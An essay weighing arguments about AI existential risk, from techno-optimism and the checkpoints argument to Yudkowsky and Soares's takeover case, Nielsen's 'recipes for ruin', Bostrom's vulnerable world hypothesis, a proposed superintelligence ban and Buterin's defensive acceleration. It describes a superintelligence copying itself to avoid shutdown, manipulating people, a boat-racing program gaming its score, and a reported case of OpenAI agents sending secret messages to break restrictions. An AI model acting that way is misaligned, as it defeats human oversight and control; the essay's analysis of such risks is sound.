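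The argument against non-proliferation is better than the argument that resilience can replace it. Restrictions that fail after a few months are still useful if defenders use those months well. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, which they blame partly on a sclerotic US federal government. If that does not change, a country that rejects restrictions may get neither kind of protection. Resilience also works best against harms that people can survive and recover from. A defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 would work well against bank fraud, but it would not be enough against a virus that could kill everyone if released once.

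### Whether soluble problems get solved in time

In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, published on his site The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, offers a more general reason for confidence. He regards safety as one of the achievements of progress, and considers seat belts as much a part of the car's history as engines. He wrote the essay for people who love technology and find talk of AI doom annoying. Crawford describes solutionism as rejecting both the complacent optimism that dismisses risks and the defeatist pessimism that would stop progress because of them. Solutionists eagerly look for risks in order to fix them.

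Crawford acknowledges that engineers and doctors made earlier technologies safer by learning from disasters. The first cars had no seat belts or turn signals, companies sold drugs without testing them, and many early X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation. He considers learning from disasters a reliable path to safety, but one that required people to die first. During the twentieth century, societies began to demand tests in advance, and Crawford thinks they were right to. He adds that the same caution, taken too far, stunted nuclear power and delayed life-saving treatments.

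His political argument is that the public is already worried, so if nobody offers a plan that lets AI development continue, governments will adopt one that stops it. He fears a regulator that approves nothing, as he thinks happened with nuclear power, and he prefers America's gradual introduction of driverless cars as a model.

Crawford says the aim of identifying risks should be to find steps towards safer technology, not to slow progress. His own example of clinical trials shows that the two can be hard to separate. Trials delay every new drug for years and keep many off the market permanently, yet he counts them as progress. If nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, following the model of drug trials would mean keeping it off the market until somebody does.

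The physicist David Deutsch gives this kind of optimism a philosophical basis in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics do not forbid, given the right knowledge. If something were impossible no matter what people knew, a law of nature would have to make it so. Deutsch writes that "all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." In his view, problems are inevitable because knowledge is always incomplete, but they can be solved.

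A problem is soluble if some possible piece of knowledge would solve it, but people still have to find that knowledge and act on it before the damage is done. Smallpox was soluble for all the thousands of years it killed people, and it still killed around 300 million in the twentieth century, long after Edward Jenner had found a vaccine. Humanity survived the disease and could keep working on it, which would be impossible after an extinction.

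Deutsch presents optimism as a way of explaining failure, not a prediction of success. He also argues against slowing everything down, because unforeseen dangers will come anyway and a society that learns slowly will be less able to meet them. That is a good argument for learning fast, but it does not settle what to learn first, and the physicist Michael Nielsen worries that some discoveries are themselves dangerous. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. As the title suggests, he is worried about timing, so he could accept everything Deutsch says about problems being soluble and keep the same estimate.

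### What past alarms can show

Many predictions of technological doom have failed. In Britain in the 1820s, before passenger locomotive service existed, one commentator quoted by Crawford thought eighteen to twenty miles an hour far too fast and hoped Parliament would set a limit of eight or nine. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Forty years later, some people sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, fearing it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

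Other dangers were real, and people removed them by deliberate effort. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol two years later, and industry switched to substitutes. Scientists expect the layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. Leaded petrol took longer to fix. Doctors warned against it in the 1920s, after workers making the additive had died, but Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021.

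These cases give some support to the normal-technology view, since most alarms were exaggerated and people eventually dealt with the real dangers. But counting failed predictions overstates the support, because a danger that people avert looks in hindsight like a false alarm. Ehrlich was wrong partly because plant breeders and governments worked to raise harvests. Ozone depletion was also easier to address than AI risk may be, because scientists could measure the damage, only a few companies made most of the gases, and the harm built up slowly enough for a treaty to work. Countries phased out leaded petrol only after several generations of children had breathed in lead.

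None of these dangers ended in human extinction, but that cannot by itself show that extinction is unlikely. If humanity had died out, nobody would be alive to record it, so historians would find no human extinction in the past whether humanity had been safe or extremely lucky. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes that this biases the evidence, and he has a point. Safe worlds are more likely than dangerous ones to have survivors, so our survival may be some evidence that our world is safe.

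Even if humanity's survival of earlier technologies is evidence of safety, it is evidence only against dangers that people have lived with for a long time. Suppose nuclear weapons had carried a 1 per cent chance each year of a war that killed everyone. Humanity would still have had about a 45 per cent chance (0.99⁸⁰) of surviving the eighty years since 1945, so its survival is only weak evidence that the risk was lower. Nobody has yet lived with superintelligence, so humanity's survival so far is no evidence about how dangerous it would be.

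The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider had better evidence that it was safe. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth, and dense stars that astronomers can still see, with more energy than the collider could produce, and no black hole has swallowed them. The experiment had in effect already been run many times, including in places where a disaster would have left survivors to observe it. Superintelligence has no such record, so optimists about it have to argue from how AI works and how people would respond.

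### Chances to intervene

One such argument is that AI could destroy humanity only after people had passed up several chances to stop it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints argument and reconstruct it from books and articles by people who find the danger overblown. In their version, people would have to build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to switch it off. The argument is that people can prevent the disaster because they could intervene at each point.

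Some arguments for this view depend on more assumptions than others. Steven Pinker, whose history of progress is Danaher's model of techno-optimism, writes that the way to deal with a malevolent and tamperproof computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to run its power stations and make its chips, so it would protect them much as people protect the plants that produce their oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, chiefly through misuse.

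Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. They argue that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people into helping it and hack into weapons systems it had not been given. They add that it could foresee an attempt to switch it off and prepare by copying itself elsewhere or making itself so essential that shutting it down would cause chaos.

They think the decision whether to build a dangerous system is more promising, but it requires people to recognise the danger before the system exists and then cooperate in not building it. Models' abilities have surprised their developers, who understand little of how the models work. Competition also rewards companies for playing down the danger. No company joined the pause that Max Tegmark's open letter called for in 2023. (One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which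 published the letter.) Cooperation has looked somewhat less hopeless since leaders began talking in 2026 about coordinating a slowdown.

The reply on the later checkpoints is weaker than it looks, because it assumes a system that is already superhuman at everything that matters. AI may instead spend years being very good at mathematics but mediocre at running a business or keeping a secret, and an off switch could work during those years. How reassuring this is depends on how long the period lasts and whether people use it. Swoboda and colleagues also say elsewhere in the paper that humanity probably gets only one chance with superintelligence, and that experts as eminent as Hinton and LeCun disagree so much about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

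Pinker's version holds up best against this criticism, but it leaves him mostly agreeing with his opponents. His advice, "Don't build one," is also what Nate Soares and the campaigners for a ban want. They differ from Pinker in thinking that companies are trying to build such a system and that good sense alone won't stop them.

### What researchers expect, and how well forecasters have done

AI researchers as a group consider catastrophe more than a remote possibility. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (AI Impacts), over half put the chance of extinction or something as bad at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half the researchers favoured slowing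 or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

Few of these researchers are simply pessimists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts also questioned 2,778 researchers. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, and 48 per cent of those optimists still saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. So roughly a third of the whole sample were both optimistic on balance and seriously worried.

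The exact percentages deserve less trust. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. They also put an even chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and on machines being able to take over every occupation by 2116. These two answers are hard to reconcile, because a job is made up of tasks and both questions concern what machines could do, not what employers would adopt. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed its question about extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method.

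Researchers who build AI are not necessarily experts on its dangers. The 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but had encountered few of the basic ideas of AI safety.

Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared his own and other people's predictions with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The table gives some of his comparisons.

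| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
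| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on economic output and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None by October 2026 |

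The forecast for mathematics came from the same 2024 AI Impacts survey that asked about extinction. Researchers who were wrong by about 28 years on a question in their own field could also be badly wrong about extinction, in either direction. But they expected progress in mathematics to take longer than it did, which weakens any confidence that rests on having decades to prepare.

### What fast progress says about slow adoption

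None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor. They distinguished capability from use because capability can advance much faster than use, and the economy in 2026 looks much as they expected. In 2025, people came round to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. This puzzled Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument had never depended on models being weak. A very capable model is therefore not evidence against it. A sudden jump in productivity or unemployment soon after a new capability appeared would be, but Todd reports no large effect on output or employment so far.

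In a 2026 note, Narayanan gives an example from his own field. AI can now write nearly all of the code at many companies, and many people had expected this to make software output explode and programmers obsolete. These companies still need programmers, they release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are much better off. He expects something similar in AI research, because even if people hand over every task they can specify, they will still have to exercise judgement between tasks.

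The figures weaken the hope that slow adoption will leave enough time. Two companies don't reach $100 billion a year in revenue unless a great many people use their products, so adoption has been quick in some places, even where its effects on the wider economy have been slower. An AI company can also use a model in its own research before anyone outside has seen it, with no customers to persuade and hardly any procedures to change.

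Narayanan thinks people can stay in control while AI does more and more of the work, as long as they keep overseeing the process at enough points and invest in understanding it. They could lose control if AI systems, unlike any earlier technology, came to design their own successors in a closed loop that no longer needed people. He thinks regulating such a loop is more important and more practical than limiting computing power.

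## The case for making an exception of superintelligence

Some of the people most enthusiastic about new technology want governments to forbid the development of superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once hoped to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible, now campaigns for a worldwide halt to this work with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Many others who share their fear began as transhumanists who, like the Extropians, hoped to escape biological limits. Nick Bostrom, for example, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Yudkowsky still hopes that biotechnology will make people more intelligent, partly so that somebody can work out how to build AI safely. This history shows that their objection to superintelligence doesn't come from a dislike of technology, though it doesn't show that they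 are right.

### A failure that leaves nobody to learn from it

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, mean the title literally, at least for a superintelligence built with methods like today's. Their argument rests on five premises:

1. Developers grow AI systems through training, and can neither write a system's aims into it nor reliably read them afterwards.
2. A system trained this way will end up with aims that its developers did not intend, even if it behaves well during training.
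3. A superintelligence with almost any such aims would achieve them better by taking resources that people need and stopping anyone from interfering.
4. It would win the resulting conflict.
5. People would get no second attempt, because the first failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

Their evidence that training produces unintended aims comes partly from evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to pass on their genes, and a taste for sugar helped because sweet food was high in energy. People kept the taste and later invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Until then, nobody could have told by watching people eat whether they wanted energy or sweetness. Similarly, an AI system's aims might match its developers' aims during training but differ once the system has more options.

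Yudkowsky and Soares explain why people would lose by comparing them to a chess player facing a modern program. The player can be sure of losing without knowing which moves the program will make. But a chess program starts with the same pieces as its opponent, whereas an AI system would start with very little while people had all the factories and armies. How quickly it could catch up would depend partly on how much of the economy people had already handed over to it.

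The case for making an exception of superintelligence rests on the premise that nobody would be left to learn from a failure. Not knowing how AI works would not set it apart from other technologies, since doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet, as an example of learning from disaster. Three Comets broke up in the air in 1953 and 1954. The crashes killed some people, but others could learn from them. De Havilland strengthened the cabin, the industry went on learning from its crashes, and airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold over the past 50 years.

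The premise that nobody could learn holds only if a misaligned AI wins. If it attacked and lost, the survivors would learn a great deal, and AI would be dangerous in the way that early aircraft were. Someone who expects the first takeover attempts to be clumsy can therefore accept that AI systems will have unintended aims and still trust trial and error. A review in Lawfare criticizes the book for leaving open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

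Yudkowsky and Soares answer that lessons from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, because a weak system has never had a real chance to take over. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't reach after launch. The comparison is less discouraging than they intend, since some probes have worked the first time. Viking 1, the first American spacecraft to attempt a landing on Mars, succeeded in 1976. But its engineers understood the physics of their machine far better than anyone understands a large AI model.

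Small doubts about each premise add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). To be 90 per cent sure of the argument, they would have to be about 98 per cent sure of every premise, and the book doesn't justify that much confidence. But a much smaller probability is enough to justify an exception. If each premise has only a 50 per cent chance, the whole argument still has about a 3 per cent chance of being right, and no regulator would let passengers board an airliner with a 3 per cent chance of crashing.

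I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* quotes a more cautious version of the argument from Scott Alexander, who says that people's intelligence let them replace chimpanzees, so "maybe AI will eventually replace us". That "maybe" is too weak to support the book's title, but it could justify stopping, depending on how likely the disaster is and how much would be lost by delaying.

### What weaker systems can show

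Barnett and colleagues' complaint about unfalsifiable doom applies to this book, but researchers can test one of the book's premises, that training produces behaviour developers did not intend, and they have found such behaviour for years. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, recalls an early case in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he gave in Berkeley in October 2025. In 2016, when he and Dario Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they wrote about a program that was learning to play a boat-racing game in which it could score points along the course. The program never finished the race. It steered its boat in circles to hit the same high-scoring barrel again and again, bouncing off walls and setting the boat on fire. Clark sees no difference in principle between that boat and a language model that learns to score well on a confusing measure of helpfulness.

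A more alarming case came to light in July 2026. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, who was promoting a ban on superintelligence, said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that over 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident supports the premise that developers do not get the behaviour they intend. It also gives some comfort to people who trust in trial and error, because OpenAI did notice and everyone survived. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that everyone survived because the agents were too weak to do worse.

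In the same speech, Clark calls himself "a true technology optimist" and says he is "deeply afraid". He uses "technology optimist" to mean someone who expects that people can build artificial general intelligence, perhaps soon. That definition concerns how powerful the technology will be, so it makes Yudkowsky an optimist too. But Clark also says he is optimistic about people's ability to align AI and make it work for them, though success isn't certain. That makes him a techno-optimist in the ordinary sense. His hope and his fear both come from expecting AI to become extremely powerful.

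In the speech, Clark asks the public to force AI companies to share what they know about job losses, harm to children and misaligned systems. He does not want to stop AI development. His example shows that one person can be both hopeful and afraid about AI, but not that such a person will want an exception for superintelligence.

### Recipes for ruin

Michael Nielsen's argument would hold even if somebody solved alignment. He wrote a book that helped bring some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders into the field, and he took part in the meeting that founded OpenAI in 2015. He then declined further involvement and came to fear that the long-run effects of AI might be terrible. He still calls himself an optimist, but thinks optimism that ignores real threats is foolish.

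Nielsen begins from the observation that understanding nature more deeply gives people more power to do harm as well as good. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern biology, but also to nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see how people could have had the benefits alone. Causing great destruction also takes fewer resources than it once did. Even the great powers could not have wiped out humanity in 1900, but by 1960 they plausibly could have, if they had devoted a sizeable share of the world's resources to it. Nielsen thinks bioengineering now puts world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller groups.

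Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks whether this trend could end in a "recipe for ruin". He means simple, cheap instructions that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. An easily made pandemic virus would qualify. Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but people are poor judges of what they might find in a part of nature they don't yet understand. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a six-megaton blast and got 15 megatons, because they had assumed that one form of the lithium in it would stay inert.

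If recipes for ruin exist, a superintelligence that speeds up science will also speed up their discovery. Alignment does not prevent this, because an obedient system would serve whoever controlled it. One of Nielsen's examples is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that in the 1980s and 1990s sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. Developers can train a model to refuse such a group, but he expects that others will strip out the safeguards and that some companies and armies will build models without them. He compares aligning AI to making matches safe. People control fire mainly by making the rest of the world harder to burn, through building materials, inspections and alarms, and the United States was spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014. He also suspects that much alignment research adds to the danger, because systems that do what customers want sell better, which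 speeds up the whole industry.

An obvious reply is that a superintelligence would find defences as quickly as it found weapons. Nielsen answers that whole societies would then have to adopt those defences, which they can do only as fast as their institutions allow. Somebody who wants to spread a virus may need one laboratory, while the defenders may have to change the air systems in millions of buildings. This argument is convincing for physical defences, but less so for those that can spread as quickly as a software update.

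Nielsen thinks it very likely that recipes for ruin exist, but he can't prove it, and he gives three reasons why proof is hard to find. A route to catastrophe that people can already describe in detail doesn't take a superintelligence to find. A convincing warning would lead people to prevent the disaster. And people who know a detailed route are usually wise enough not to publish it. These reasons would explain why evidence is scarce if he is right, but it would be just as scarce if no such recipes existed. Without proof, people rely on intuition, which Nielsen thinks depends on their training. He suspects that physicists and chemists, who know how much power is hidden in matter, find recipes for ruin more plausible than economists do. If so, neither side should be very confident in its intuition.

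Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would hold even if there were no easy weapons to discover, and Nielsen's would hold even if misalignment were completely solved, so anyone who wants to dismiss the case for an exception has to answer both. Nielsen's practical conclusion is less definite than theirs. He wants better ideas and institutions for supplying safety, and is still wondering what a healthy approach to superintelligence would look like.

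### Bostrom's urn and earlier inventions

In 2019 Bostrom generalised the worry about dangerous discoveries into what he called the vulnerable world hypothesis. He pictures inventors drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

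*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum post that extracts his definitions, gives his claim that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use a doomsday weapon. Devastation can fall well short of extinction. *Civilizational vulnerabilities* gives Bostrom's threshold as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He distinguishes four ways such devastation could happen.

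| Type of vulnerability | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | People use a technology without knowing that it is deadly | An atomic bomb that sets fire to the atmosphere |
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make from common materials |
| Type 2a | Powerful states are able to cause devastation and have an incentive to | A nuclear first strike that the victim could not answer |
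| Type 2b | Many people each do slight harm, and the harm adds up | A climate much more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours |

Nielsen's recipes for ruin belong to Type 1. A misaligned superintelligence comes closest to Type 0, because its builders would expect it to be useful.

If every invention had the same small chance of being a black ball, people would eventually draw one. At one chance in 1,000, the chance of getting through 1,000 inventions safely would be about 37 per cent, and the chance of getting through 5,000 would be less than 1 per cent. But inventors choose where to look, and Nielsen points out that this choice matters because most possible technologies will never exist, however hard people look for them. Whether an invention is a black ball can also depend on what was invented before it. Long-range nuclear missiles would be less dangerous in a world that had built a working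 missile shield first.

One objection is that this reasoning would also have stopped earlier technologies. The objection succeeds against the urn argument taken alone. Any basic research might turn up a black ball, so people who refused to take that chance would have given up quantum mechanics in the 1920s, and the transistor with it. Nielsen gives this example himself and notes that few people would accept the trade. Bostrom does not want to halt technology either, and instead looks to far stronger policing and global governance.

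Nielsen singles out superintelligence because it could speed up discovery. Without that speedup, he would probably leave the problem to future generations, because people have coped surprisingly well so far. If a superintelligence made discoveries a hundred times as fast, people would have a hundredth of the time to deal with each one. The case for an exception therefore depends on how much intelligence can speed up science. Many experiments take a long time however clever the experimenter is, and Nielsen expects a superintelligence to remove many of these bottlenecks but not all.

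Some acceleration has already begun in AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research. But AI researchers run their experiments on computers, so their field is a poor guide to how fast biology could advance.

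The objection is much weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Trains and vaccines have no aims of their own, and when they failed, nearly everyone survived to improve them. The closest earlier case is the atomic bomb, because physicists in the 1940s investigated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end almost all life. They calculated that it could not. The rule "don't risk a failure that nobody survives" would have required that calculation, and nobody has a comparable one for superintelligence.

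### What a ban would cover

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". The preamble says that innovative AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". More than 71,000 people have signed. They include five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

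A techno-optimist could accept the safety condition, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as drug laws do. The public-support condition is harder to accept, because it would let a nervous public block a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe. Techno-optimists think public fear blocked nuclear power in the same way. Scientific consensus could also take a very long time, given how much Hinton and LeCun still disagree, so an officially temporary ban might last for decades.

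The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) explains that the ban covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, but it has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar shares some of the optimists' hopes. In Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he says that the bill would not pause all AI, and he looks forward to medical breakthroughs.

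People who want a halt disagree about whether anyone should stop alone. Alexander supports a global pause but objects to telling cautious companies and countries to stop regardless of what their rivals do, since that could leave them worse placed if the pause never comes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to carry on. He concedes Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and much of the hope lies in preparing for that.

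Many techno-optimists fear that an exception, once granted, will spread, and the bill gives them good reason to. On a plain reading, it would outlaw AI that millions of people already use. As Reason points out, it bans superintelligence and also any system with even one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to it. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors themselves had said that today's models can automate such research. Another is the capacity to deceive people, and almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie.

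Gary Marcus, who has asked the Senate for an AI agency and thinks a pause of several years may be necessary, opposes the bill for similar reasons. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) calls a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI too broad and says it would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute that would let developers keep making narrow tools and models well below the frontier. They could build more general and autonomous systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. This wording still makes an exception of superintelligence, but it gives companies a reason to work on meeting the conditions for building it.

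Not all past restrictions have spread. In 1974 biologists agreed to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different species. They replaced the moratorium with safety guidelines after a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, and by 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria. America's 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land had a worse result. It was meant to spare people the noise of sonic booms, but regulators wrote it as a speed limit, so for half a century it also banned supersonic aircraft quiet enough not to disturb anyone.

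The list of precursor traits repeats that mistake, because it bans abilities whether or not a system is dangerous. Aguirre's wording avoids it by using developers' ability to control the system as the test, but nobody yet knows how to measure control over a system more capable than its examiners. Superintelligence is also harder to separate from the AI that techno-optimists want than risky DNA experiments were from safe ones. Developers use the same chips and much the same training methods for both kinds of AI, and a general model that helps doctors today may be an early version of the system the law is meant to stop.

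## Defensive acceleration: speeding up technologies that protect people

Besides banning superintelligence, people can reduce the danger by developing protective technologies sooner, so that they are ready when needed. Vitalik Buterin calls his version of this idea defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He proposed it in an essay in November 2023, a month after Andreessen published his manifesto. The people he thanked for comments included both Nate Soares and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm.

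### Changing the order of inventions

The idea is older than Buterin's name for it. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom recommended "differential technological development", which means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the danger from other technologies. In biology, for instance, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

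Speeding up protective technologies can help even if nobody can permanently prevent a dangerous one. Suppose a cheap method of making pandemic viruses will arrive in 20 years, and factories able to supply a new vaccine within weeks will arrive in 25. People would have no defence for five years. If the factories arrived three years earlier and the method two years later, the gap would close, though neither change would be enough by itself.

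Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish safety technologies, which make a risky technology less harmful (a catalytic converter on a car); defensive technologies, which protect people against it (a vaccine against a virus); and substitutes, which provide the same benefit with less risk (a solar panel in place of a coal plant). Governments have deliberately pushed low-emission energy technologies ahead of others, which is evidence that the approach is practical.

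Defensive acceleration depends on predicting which technologies will matter, and AI researchers have recently been wrong by decades about their own field. This is less of a problem for protections that are worth having anyway, such as clean indoor air.

### Where Buterin departs from Andreessen

Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he presents a century of life-expectancy figures in which the world wars are brief dips in an enormous rise, and he calls the cost of even a decade of delay "incredibly high". He thinks American drug regulators are far too cautious. But he argues that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that companies maximizing profit will not automatically find the right direction.

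Andreessen says technology can fix the problems technology causes. Buterin agrees that it often does, but adds that people have to decide to fix them. When he visited China in 2014, smog was shortening lives by an estimated five years or more, and by 2020 the air often seemed as clean as in many Western cities. Solar panels became cheap because decades of worry about climate change led governments and companies to pay for the research.

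People had time to respond in each of these cases, but Buterin doubts they would with AI. He thinks a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would leave islands of civilisation to rebuild, whereas a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors. He therefore rejects comparisons between AI and the printing press or the aeroplane. He sees AI as a new kind of mind that may overtake people, with few precedents, such as humans overtaking monkeys.

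Buterin would worry even if AI killed nobody. A person giving orders to a superintelligence would know less than it did and think more slowly. He compares the superintelligence to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old and could probably talk the child into signing a paper that set the adult free. Competition would also push societies to hand decisions to AI, because those that did would outperform those that insisted on human control. He fears that people would end up as pets. This concern goes further than Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because it applies even to an AI system that starts out obedient.

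Buterin also fears tyranny. Distance and limited attention used to protect people from their rulers, who could not watch everyone and had to rely on local officials. He notes that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and suspects that similar tools would let a five-person board rule a country.

### Why defence should favour freedom

The "d" in d/acc also stands for decentralisation and democracy, because Buterin thinks free societies do best where attacking is hard. Where attacking is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest takes over, or to submit to someone who offers protection. His favourite example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent while most power stayed with its cantons. He contrasts it with the Eurasian steppe, where armies could ride in from any direction.

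The evidence from geography is weak, since Afghanistan is also mountainous and hard to conquer, but few people would call it free. Buterin's better argument is that protection reduces the need for coercion. Police have less reason to spy on everyone in search of hackers if computers are secure, and governments have less reason to confine people to their homes if a vaccine arrives quickly.

He saw how badly groups handle coercion when he advised Gitcoin, which lets members of the Ethereum community decide how to divide money among open-source projects. Some members objected to payments to Twitter personalities, so he suggested letting people pay to reduce a project's share. Many members hated the idea. He concluded that communities find it much easier to agree on rewarding good work than on punishing harm. Defensive technologies such as locks and air filters avoid this problem because they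 work without anyone having to agree on who is guilty.

Defence alone does not guarantee freedom. A castle protected the lord who could afford it and helped him dominate everyone else, and Buterin says he does not want that kind of defence. To meet the goals of d/acc, a technology also has to be cheap or open enough for ordinary people to have it.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defence into the protection of physical things and the protection of information. Physical defence can be large in scale, such as protecting power supplies, or microscopic, such as protection against viruses. He divides the defence of information by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. He calls it cyber defence when almost everyone agrees, as when someone empties a stranger's bank account, and info defence when people often disagree, as they do about who is spreading falsehoods.

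| Kind of defence | Example | How it protects people |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | Starlink satellite internet | Keeps a country online when an enemy cuts its cables |
| Biological | Far-ultraviolet lamps | Kill airborne viruses in occupied rooms, with light that hardly penetrates skin |
| Cyber | Zero-knowledge proofs | Let people prove that they are citizens of a country without revealing who they are |
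| Information | Community Notes | Adds corrections to misleading posts on the social network X |

Starlink is a defensive technology that fails the test of decentralisation. It kept Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion, but one company runs it, and in 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch it on near Crimea.

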